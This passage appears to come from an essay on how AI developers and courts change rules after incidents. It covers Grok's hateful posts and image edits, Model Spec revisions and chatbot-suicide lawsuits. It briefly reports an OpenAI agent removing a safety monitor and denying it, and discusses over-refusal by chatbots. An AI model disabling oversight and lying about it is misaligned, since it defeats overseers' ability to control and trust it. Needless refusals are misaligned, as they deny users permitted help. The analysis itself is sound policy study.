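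xAI gave a different explanation in an apology on July 12. Late on July 7, a software update had accidentally brought back some old instructions for the version of Grok that replies on X. They stayed in use for 16 hours, until xAI switched the replies off. The company then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and it blamed three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

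These instructions work badly together in a thread full of hate speech, because a model that matches the tone will add more of it. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. If so, the harm came from a rule that nobody at the company had meant to be in force. xAI also said the instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging. Apparently a better general rule existed, but a more specific one overrode it.

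The line that xAI deleted on July 8 was not among the three it later blamed. It does sound similar to them, and a company whose chatbot is praising Hitler can reasonably remove anything suspicious before investigating. But the case for the deletion weakened once xAI blamed other lines. Deleting the line might make Grok more evasive about true but unpopular claims, or it might only stop encouraging Grok to be provocative. xAI's apology did not report a test of either possibility.

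The deleted line may itself have been a reaction to a single case. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the answer a major failure, complained that Grok was parroting the legacy media, and said he was working on it. The July 6 edit also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI never said the June answer led to the July edit. If it did, Musk's annoyance at one political answer changed the instructions for many conversations on other subjects.

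### Edited photographs of real people

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok alter pictures that other people had posted. Many users asked it to put the women in the pictures into bikinis or underwear, and some of the pictures showed children.

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. The policy mostly told users what they must not do, and a picture of a stranger in a bikini isn't clearly pornographic. For pictures of adults, the episode is therefore best described as a missing rule. For pictures of children it was a broken one, since nobody could have read the policy as allowing them.

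X and Musk first treated the problem as user misconduct, warning in early January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for subscribers too. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where those images are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating.

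The new restriction is closely fitted to the event that prompted it, much as Superfund was to Love Canal. It covers revealing clothing, so it would not obviously stop someone from adding bruises to a woman's face or removing her headscarf, but it would stop a swimwear shop from editing a picture of its own model with her consent. It applied to Grok on X, and reporters soon found that the separate Grok app could still undress people in images.

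But the cases behind this rule were common as well as widely publicized. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized images of people, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate does not measure how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Even so, a developer would have been roughly right to treat the public complaints as typical of how people were using the tool.

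| | GPT-4o flattery | Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule beforehand | Model Spec forbade flattery | Old instructions to match a post's tone and not fear offending | Ban on pornographic depictions, aimed at users |
| First response | Edited system prompt | Deleted a line and switched off replies | Warned users |
| Main repair | Restored the old model | Removed the old instructions | Blocked edits showing revealing clothing |
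| Time until main repair began | 3 days after full release | Within days | About 3 weeks |
| Classification | Broken rule | Harmful rule | Missing rule for adults, broken rule for children |

### Six revisions of the Model Spec

Each of these episodes is well known because something went badly wrong. A list of every revision to a set of rules gives a fairer picture of where changes come from. OpenAI provides most of one by publishing dated versions of the Model Spec and describing many of the changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. It announced six revisions between the start of 2025 and October 2026:

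| Revision | Main changes | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2025 | More freedom to discuss controversial ideas; fuller list of reasons to refuse | Outside feedback, research, experience with users, pilot studies |
| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents; a new style of refusal; clearer levels of authority | New products and public input |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | Supporting people's well-being |
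| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Making its approach to teenagers explicit |
| August 18, 2026 | More on teenagers; handling false premises; old guidance removed | Clarity, and some guidance had become outdated |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; most style rules removed | More capable models need judgment where instructions run out |

None of the six announcements names an incident as the cause, though some of the stated reasons are purposes rather than causes. "Supporting people's well-being" explains what the October 2025 revision was for, but not why OpenAI wrote it that month. That revision and the December one followed extensive publicity and litigation about teenagers and users in distress, so incidents probably influenced both.

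The September 2025 revision is the clearest example of public input. OpenAI credited several improvements, including some to the sections on safety limits and seeking the truth, to a process of gathering views that it calls collective alignment. Input solicited this way does not depend on which incidents make the news, but people who comment on rules in the abstract may not foresee the situations in which the rules will matter.

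The same revision contained rules for AI agents, which can take actions such as spending money or deleting files. An agent must stay within a scope that the user has agreed to. It should also prefer actions that it can reverse, and tell the user about those it can't. OpenAI linked these rules to the release of its ChatGPT agent, so it was writing them at least partly in advance, as a legislature can. No user had to lose files first, though OpenAI may well have seen agents make such mistakes in its own tests.

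Not every revision made the rules stricter. In February 2025, OpenAI adopted the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model doesn't cause significant harm. In September, it replaced its guidance on refusals with what it calls safe completion, in which the model gives whatever help it safely can instead of simply declining. OpenAI expected this to make answers near the safety limits more helpful.

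The revisions that probably owe most to incidents added restrictions, while those that loosened the rules came from feedback, research and new models. This is what one would expect if the public mostly hears about harmful answers. But with only six revisions, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the rules for agents don't fit it, because they were restrictions that followed a new product.

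The Model Spec's revision dates alone can also make OpenAI's response to an incident seem later than it was. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. The matching guidance appeared in the Spec 24 days later, although the Spec usually changes before the models do.

The next listed revision came four and a half months after the GPT-4o incident. OpenAI's summary of it mentions additional guidance on the model's default personality but no change to the rule against flattery. Smaller edits could have gone unannounced, since the summaries cover only highlights and OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would stop publishing a blog post for every update. A fuller public changelog exists, but the entry Mowshowitz quotes from it describes the change but gives no reason for it.

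### The October 2026 reorganization

Rules that developers add one at a time can pile up. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec removed many such rules and grouped the rest under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision replaced most of the detailed style guidance with the expectation that the model adapt its style to what people prefer.

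OpenAI had said in March that one reason for such removals was that some rules existed only because earlier models were not intelligent enough to work out the right behavior from general principles. For example, the Spec used to tell models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. A rule like this becomes unnecessary when the model improves, whether or not an incident prompted it.

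Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions, found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute limits and the basic order in which instructions override each other stayed the same. He objected to some of the deletions. Two of the deleted sections had told the model to love humanity and to be curious, and he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

OpenAI kept the stronger defaults, including the one against telling people what they want to hear. A user can ask the model to argue for one side of an issue, but the model should not slant its answers because it guesses that the user wants this. The new text also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". That describes what went wrong with GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not mention the incident, and such a general principle could have come from many sources.

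A recent incident makes it harder to tell what caused the changes. Constantin notes that only a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The new Spec has a section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown. Under the Spec, the model should also not get around restrictions by delegating the forbidden action, and should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the situation looks like a test.

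The dates alone don't show that the incident produced these rules. A week is too short to reorganize a document that dozens of people help to write, but OpenAI could have known about the incident long before it told the public. The changes also don't all fit a response to the incident. OpenAI expanded its guidance on controlling side effects but lowered its authority, from a rule that nobody could override to one that users can. A developer responding to the incident would more likely have raised that section's authority. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

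### The side effects that nobody published

Judging whether these changes distorted the rules requires knowing their side effects as well as what they prevented. The announcements provide very little of this information. OpenAI's notes on the Model Spec revisions, xAI's apology for the July posts, and X's announcement of the restriction on edited photographs gave no figures for needless refusals or any other side effect. OpenAI reported a fall in sycophancy for GPT-5, but it did not say how often the model made the opposite mistake, such as criticizing a good haiku to avoid seeming to flatter its author.

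There are hints that caution made models less helpful. In March 2026 OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing. It said that the update reflected user feedback and that such problems don't always show up in standard tests. One would expect these complaints after a developer had tightened its rules too far, but also about almost any chatbot, and OpenAI did not connect them to an earlier change.

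OpenAI's published tests measure whether models follow the Model Spec, not whether its rules are good. Suppose OpenAI adopted a rule that a model must never judge a user's business plan. A model that always refused to do so would get a perfect score, but its users would lose useful feedback. Following a distorted rule more closely makes its effects worse. OpenAI also cautions that comparisons over time are slightly unfair to older models, because it grades them against rules written after they were trained.

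A developer could measure this directly without much difficulty by running a random sample of harmless requests under the old rule and the new one and counting the needless refusals. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 31,000 requests for each version. It would then have to do the same for harmful answers and decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

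Even without such numbers, a record of changes can show that a company left a sound rule alone after a model broke it, as OpenAI apparently did with its rule against flattery. It can also show that a company deleted a line it did not later blame for the incident, or wrote a restriction focused on one kind of clothing. These details give reasons to suspect or doubt distortion, but they can't be used to measure it, because nobody has observed what a rule written from a representative set of cases would have done.

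Outsiders can repeat only part of the work. The February 2025 text is still public, so anyone can read the rule that GPT-4o broke. But OpenAI withdrew the faulty update within five days of starting its release, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

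## Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Some public incidents lead to lawsuits, so a judge and a developer may both make rules in response to the same death. In the best-known chatbot suits, the developers have changed their rules several times, while the courts have decided very little.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that play characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court that October. The defendants were the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had since rehired the founders. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the app's design manipulated users like her son by presenting a chatbot as a real person and even a lover.

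The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to Middle Tennessee State University's site on the First Amendment. She also held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas expressed in it.

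If a chatbot is a product, its maker may be liable even if the maker was not careless. MacPherson had to show that Buick was negligent, but under the later doctrine of strict product liability, the victim has to show only that the product was defective and caused the injury.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would lead lawyers to bring more such cases, though Goldman thought early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the case one of first impression, meaning that no court had decided the question before. FIRE also notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit.

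The parties settled before an appeals court could rule. On January 7, 2026, they told the court they had reached "a mediated settlement in principle" (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other families' cases (Duffy, CNN, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court papers did not disclose the terms.

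### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability and negligence, both for ChatGPT's design and for failing to warn users about it.

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

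The Raines also challenged OpenAI's written rules, alleging in October 2025 that the company had loosened its guidance on self-harm in the year before Adam died. They said that older guidance required the model to refuse such conversations, while the May 2024 Model Spec required it to stay in the conversation, let the user feel heard and encourage them to seek help. On this view, the failure lay in a harmful rule, which the model may have been following.

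The newer rule has a reasonable basis, since a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. A court can't tell from Adam's death which instruction saves more lives. It would have to examine many other conversations, including those of people who kept talking, got help and never sued.

In November 2025, two groups that represent plaintiffs filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, as Fortune (2025) reported. Those plaintiffs then asked for a single judge to handle all the California cases, arguing that OpenAI would raise the same defenses in each and that courts had few appellate rulings to guide them. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, granted the request and coordinated twelve suits, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, perhaps because they had sued first and had the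 most to lose by waiting. The order paused arguments over whether the claims were legally sound until a coordination judge took over.

Judge Ethan Schulman has since taken over, and in August 2026 he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability would not apply.

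### Nine states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits share the same outside lawyers and many identical passages.

These are consumer-protection suits, so they mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and that its AI agents broke into other companies' systems. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT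 safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said in a statement that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

OpenAI's newest protections were eight weeks old when the states sued. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that nobody has shown that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, had said a week earlier that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

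### When the rules changed

The two developers announced most of their changes on the day of a lawsuit or while one was pending.

| Date | In court | Developer's change |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces stricter models for minors and clearer reminders that its chatbots aren't people |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
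| May 21, 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | No comparable announcement |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI says parental controls are coming |
| September 2025 | Raine pending | OpenAI announces a plan to estimate users' ages and releases parental controls |
| October 29, 2025 | Garcia pending | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| December 18, 2025 | Raine and others pending | OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec |
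| January 7, 2026 | Garcia settles | Terms undisclosed |
| January 20, 2026 | Raine and others pending | OpenAI starts rolling out age estimation |
| August 18, 2026 | Coordinated suits and Florida's suit pending | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue | OpenAI points to protections it already has |

The dates don't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. A suit over a child's death draws heavy press coverage the same day, so the effect of the legal threat is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. Companies also faced other pressures. Federal regulators opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and OpenAI announced its age-estimation plan on the day that Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate. Some of the work must also have begun earlier, since parental controls take time to design.

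Defendants have a reason to avoid making changes, since a jury could take them as a confession. Federal courts exclude evidence of later safety measures when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence or a defect. California's courts exclude it in negligence cases but have allowed it under strict product liability since 1974. By adopting new safeguards, OpenAI therefore ran some risk that the Raines could use them against it.

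### What a developer pays to avoid a precedent

Priest and Klein's asymmetric-stakes hypothesis suggests that a developer facing many similar suits should pay more to settle a case than the case is worth to the family suing. Suppose a family sues for $10 million, both sides think the family has a 50 percent chance of winning, and each side would save $1 million by settling. A ruling for the family would also add $1 million to the developer's costs in each of 32 other suits.

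| | Only suit | One of 33 suits |
|---|---|---|
| Family's gain from winning | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer's loss from losing | $10 million | $42 million |
| Least the family will accept | $4 million | $4 million |
| Most the developer will pay | $6 million | $22 million |

The room for a deal grows from $2 million to $18 million. Even a family certain of winning, which would accept no less than $9 million, would get that amount unless the developer put the family's chances below 19 percent. Without other suits, the developer would pay that much only if it put the family's chances at 80 percent or more.

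Character.AI's behavior fits the theory. It lost an important ruling and faced lawsuits from several families, then settled with five of them before an appeals court could turn the ruling into a precedent. But around two thirds of American civil cases settle, and few companies would want a jury to hear a mother describe her son's death. Google was also a defendant and could easily pay. This one group of settlements is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

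OpenAI has kept fighting the Raines, which fits the theory because settling with them would mostly postpone the ruling, since 32 other families are waiting to ask for the same one. A settlement would avoid the extra $32 million in the example only if it prevented the ruling. Character.AI could remove the known threat by settling a handful of cases together, while OpenAI would have to settle dozens and then deal with nine states. Generous payments could also attract new plaintiffs. Keeping the amounts secret would help little, because a few law firms bring many of the suits and would know what their previous clients received.

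Those firms also narrow the difference in stakes, because a firm with many cases has almost as much to gain from a favorable precedent as the developer has to lose. Edelson PC (2026), which represents the Raines, says it has filed more cutting-edge suits against AI companies than any other firm. But a firm's clients decide whether to settle, and a grieving family may reasonably prefer money and privacy to setting a precedent.

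So the theory can explain both a company that settled and one that didn't, which is Gelbach's complaint about models of this kind. A better test would be possible if some of the 33 suits eventually reached judgment and others settled. The theory predicts that OpenAI would settle the suits with the worst facts and try the ones it expects to win, such as a suit by an adult whom ChatGPT had repeatedly urged to get help. Appeals courts would then make the law of chatbot harm from cases unusually favorable to developers.

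### New rules without a ruling

Garcia's suit set no binding precedent. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Binding law gives other chatbot companies no more reason than it did in 2024 to stop letting a 14-year-old fall in love with a chatbot character.

Ten weeks before it settled, Character.AI had nevertheless said it would end open-ended chat for minors. That change went further than Conway's ruling, which only allowed the case to continue. It also applied to the app's young users everywhere, whereas a federal appeals court's precedent would have bound only trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. But the precedent would have applied to every company sued there, and Character.AI could not have reversed it later, as it could its own policy.

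Courts can also act quickly without making general law. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT, saying he would use it to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued. The order covered only his account and did not decide what OpenAI owes anyone else.

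The state suits could end in a settlement, which would fall somewhere in between. In August 2026, Meta agreed to new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Such a settlement imposes detailed obligations on one company but none on its competitors, so Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures, the Associated Press reports. If OpenAI and the states instead litigate to the end, nine state court systems will rule on similar claims and could easily disagree, as state courts did over construction disputes.

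A developer can also change its own rules and remove chatbot features without weighing its users' right to receive speech, because the First Amendment restricts only government. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes Character.AI's argument that a court-ordered redesign would violate that right. Judge Conway had let the company raise the right, so she would have had to weigh the interests of users who were not parties to the case before ordering any changes.

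### Who gains and who loses from the under-18 rules

The argument for special rules is based on the severity of the harm. A death can't be undone, teenagers are more impulsive than adults, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning when nobody else is. The danger also extends beyond the families who sued. OpenAI's own estimates imply that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A developer that waited for a court to settle the law would have left these users unprotected for years.

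OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the current safeguards. ChatGPT automatically gives the teen version to anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. This version restricts material on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex. The Model Spec's updated rules for minors also forbid ChatGPT to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Parents who link accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

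The ban on romance would have fit Sewell Setzer's case well, although that case involved a different company's app. It fits some later cases less closely. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. According to Focal News, his father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a mentor in philosophy and romanticized death. OpenAI had written its principles for minors before his death. If the allegations are true, either the system failed to identify Mathias as a minor or the model broke the rules meant to protect him, and new rules would fix neither problem.

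Age limits also do not protect adults in danger, and six of the seven suits filed in November 2025 involved such adults. OpenAI's guidance on delusions and emotional reliance covers them, but teenagers, who make the most sympathetic plaintiffs, get the most elaborate protections.

Other adults get protections they don't want. In 2025, OpenAI planned to treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure of their age. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors.

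| Age-estimation setting | Minors in the teen version | Adults in the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of minors, misplaces 5% of adults | 9.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Catches 99% of minors, misplaces 20% of adults | 9.9 million | 18 million |

In this invented example, the stricter setting puts about 34 more adults in the teen version for each additional minor it catches. That could still be worthwhile if the harm to each adult is small. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), misplaced users can verify their age and leave the teen version. Until they do, an adult taking an evening class may get a reminder to work through the homework step by step. Adults with a private reason for using a chatbot, such as an illness or a violent partner, may be the least willing to prove their age and so the most likely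 to stay in the teen version.

Parental alerts can also harm teenagers. A 17-year-old who knows that a parent may get an alert might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and not tell anyone else. OpenAI says it limits what the alerts reveal, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Lawsuits are unlikely to expose this harm, because a conversation that never took place leaves no record for a family to find.

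Privacy is the hardest objection to meet, because protecting minors better requires knowing more about all users. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbots whose memory builds a psychiatric profile of children. Estimating age from how people use a chatbot also requires analyzing everyone's behavior, including that of adults. The states accuse OpenAI of collecting too much data about children and of doing too little to find out which users are children, but doing more to identify them could mean collecting even more data about them.

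## Where courts and AI developers differ as rule-makers

Some legal scholars think AI developers should borrow methods from the courts. Developers that do so might also face the courts' problem with unrepresentative cases, though they differ from courts in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger.

### Alignment as a kind of judging

Alignment means getting AI systems to act on the instructions and values people intend. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), argues that it has the same structure as judging. A judge finds patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new dispute, and a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. The patterns often support several answers, so someone has to say which values should decide between them.

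Caputo pairs two theories of law with two ways of training a model. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should choose the interpretation that fits most past decisions and gives the law its best moral justification. Caputo compares this to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model score answers against written principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges reason mainly by analogy to past cases, so that people who disagree about justice can still agree on results. An OpenAI-funded project at the University of Washington applies that idea to AI by building a collection of decided cases for models to follow. Nobody had trained a model on the collection when Caputo wrote.

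He would combine the two methods. A principle such as fairness gives a model little guidance, because the model fills in the meaning from its training data. People should therefore choose principles and then decide concrete cases that show what they mean by each one.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI systems could obey the content of the law, interpret their own rules by legal methods, and work within legal structures such as an agent's duty of loyalty. For example, if a system prompt contains only the words "respect privacy" and a user asks the model to unmask an anonymous account, a model trained in legal methods would consider how people had resolved similar cases and what the instruction was for. Kolt and colleagues present these proposals as a minimum standard for safe AI, to which developers would have to add.

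Caputo touches on selection when he describes the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Hart's standard example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover an ambulance or a child's tricycle. Most uses of a rule are easy, but the disputes that reach court tend to be doubtful, because the parties have less to fight about when the answer is clear. Priest and Klein's model predicts the same pattern. Caputo uses the point to explain how precedents fill in a rule's meaning, but he doesn't ask there whether they fairly represent the cases the rule governs.

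Kolt and colleagues criticize AI developers for choosing their models' principles out of public view. They see the testing of law in real disputes as one of its strengths, because the law becomes more complete as precedents accumulate. But they take for granted that those disputes will reach court. In Parameswaran's model, the cases that would complete the law may never get there, because nobody has a reason to bring them.

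### Reflective equilibrium and the cases it needs

The Washington researchers hope that deciding cases together will bring people to a reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person starts with general principles and firm judgments about particular cases. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever she trusts less, and she continues until the two are consistent.

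Suppose a rule-maker believes that a chatbot should never help anyone get past the lock on another person's phone. Then she considers a mother who wants to unlock her missing son's phone because it may show where he went. The rule-maker is more confident that the chatbot should help the mother than she is in her principle, so she adds an exception for emergencies. Next she considers a stalker who tells the same story, and she revises the exception.

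If she never thinks of the stalker, she stops after the mother. Her principle and her judgments agree, and the method gives her no way to notice that anything is missing. Rawls set aside judgments that people make when they are upset or stand to gain, but this doesn't affect which cases she gets to judge.

The method is more vulnerable to missing kinds of cases than to wrong proportions. One good counterexample is enough to change a principle, so it doesn't matter much if she considers nine mothers and one stalker. Proportions matter more when a model is trained on decided cases, because it learns from how often each pattern appears. Nine mothers and one stalker could teach it to believe the story. A developer that used the same cases to settle its principles and train its models would need to watch for both problems.

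The Washington collection could have both problems. The researchers took some of their starting cases from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice. One case concerned legal strategy for a mobile game company. The researchers showed legal experts five ways an AI might respond, from a warning to a specific answer, and asked what would change their preference. The experts said it would matter if many of the players were children. A language model then wrote new versions of the case that varied such details, and members of the public judged the AI's answers to them.

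Varying the details can turn a few cases into thousands, but every version of the mobile game case is still about a mobile game. People who never post on legal forums contribute none of the original cases. Caputo objects to letting experts decide which details vary, arguing that they will overlook what matters to groups they don't belong to. He would let the public choose principles and have a language model invent cases to test those principles.

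*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a shorter paper with a similar proposal, acknowledges that cases invented by language models may cluster around a word's most ordinary meaning, because the models tend to produce likely text. If so, invented cases would be skewed in roughly the opposite direction from litigated ones. For a rule banning vehicles from a park, they would include too many cars and too few ambulances. Mixing the two kinds of cases might help, but making the errors cancel would require knowing how large each one is.

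### Having to decide the case

A court that hears a case usually has to rule for one side. Schauer suspects that this obligation makes courts more prone to distortion than a rule-maker who imagines a striking case and can set it aside. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

A developer has more ways than a court to respond to a case without changing its rules, such as restoring an older model or closing an account. A new rule also tends to come too late for the person whose case prompted it. MacPherson won damages from Buick, but no change to Character.AI's rules could help Sewell Setzer, who had already died. A developer therefore has less reason than a judge to bend a rule out of sympathy for one person, though it may still want to protect others in a similar position.

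Publicity can restore the pressure to respond to a particular case. In Shahshahani's model, the weight e measures how much a court cares about getting the present case right. For a developer under attack in the press, the equivalent is the value of being able to announce that this failure won't happen again, which could easily exceed the pity a judge feels for a litigant. A developer's freedom not to decide therefore probably reduces distortion from ordinary complaints, but it may do little after a public incident. That freedom also adds a layer of selection, because a developer can ignore any complaint that hasn't attracted attention.

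### How long a mistake lasts

A court needs another case to correct a bad precedent. Schauer points out that a clear precedent discourages such cases, since the side it disfavors expects to lose. Meanwhile, courts may extend the mistake into neighboring areas of law. When a suitable case arrives, it may have odd facts of its own, and the correction may introduce a new error.

A developer can delete a bad instruction the same day, so its mistakes should not last as long as a court's, but they may be more frequent. Schauer observes that a rule that gives the right result 99 percent of the time can look bad to someone who sees only the other 1 percent, and he worries that courts tinker with rules too much for this reason. Precedent at least slows courts down, but it doesn't slow a developer with the same skewed view.

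The two effects can offset each other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a court distorts a particular rule once every 20 years and takes 10 years to correct it. A developer distorts a similar rule three times a year and takes two months to correct it each time. Both rules are distorted half the time.

Real developers may do better or worse than this, depending largely on whether they revisit edits they made in a hurry, which nothing obliges them to do. A losing litigant can appeal, but a user who gets a needless refusal doesn't know which incident caused it. Weak precedent makes it easier both to distort rules and to undo the distortion, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

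### Seeing the cases that never arrived

Judges learn about other people's situations mostly from the parties, briefs by outside groups and published research. The driver whose trunk was empty appears in none of these unless somebody has studied her. Schauer thinks good rules need large-scale factual inquiry, and he doubts that institutions built to decide single cases can do it well. So he favors agencies that make rules separately from deciding disputes, and expert committees like those that revise the federal rules of evidence.

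A company that runs its own chatbot is closer to such an agency than to a court. It can correct for the skew in its complaints by sampling recorded conversations that nobody complained about. It can also test a rule on stored requests before adopting it, while a court can't decide a thousand past disputes again to test a proposed precedent.

Hadfield objected that courts miss evidence against a rule because the rule changes what people do. An AI developer can recover some of this evidence. If its rule makes the model refuse a class of questions, the developer can have a test version answer them and check how many answers would have been harmless. But it can't test the questions people never sent because they had given up asking.

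Of the five differences, this one most reduces the risk of distortion, but only if the developer examines its records and gives them more weight than headlines. Privacy rules and promises limit how much of them it can examine. A developer that releases its model for others to download and run may see none of the resulting conversations, and would then depend on the cases that come to it, much as a court does.

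### Who argues the other side

In a lawsuit, a lawyer is paid to argue that the sympathetic party should lose. Buick's lawyers, for example, had a strong incentive to tell the court what a new rule would cost manufacturers. Such arguments can stop a judge from treating an unusual case as typical, and they are most useful when the losing side resembles the people the rule will later burden.

A complaint about a chatbot usually has no such opponent. When relatives, journalists and officials demand that a model stop discussing some subject, the people who benefit from discussing it don't know that anyone is deciding the question. Staff who want the product to stay useful may object on their behalf, but colleagues may discount the objection because those staff also want people to keep using the product. The lack of an opponent makes distortion more likely and favors restriction after incidents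 that get publicity.

Opposing parties only partly protect courts from skewed case selection. They cause much of that selection themselves, since they decide what to settle and what to appeal. Each cares more about winning than about informing the judge, and neither speaks for absent people whose interests differ from its own. In the search cases, the prosecutor and the defendant may both argue well without either representing the innocent driver.

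Before a rule change took effect, a developer could have one employee argue against it on behalf of the users it would burden, using a random sample of their requests. Someone outside the product team would then decide. This would take staff time and cause some delay, and it could become a formality if the employee arguing against changes never won.

### Giving reasons in public

Appeals courts explain their precedential rulings in published opinions. Kolt and colleagues say such explanations matter because they show respect for the people a decision affects and let outsiders check officials they can't watch in real time. In American administrative law, whether an agency's decision is legal can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it.

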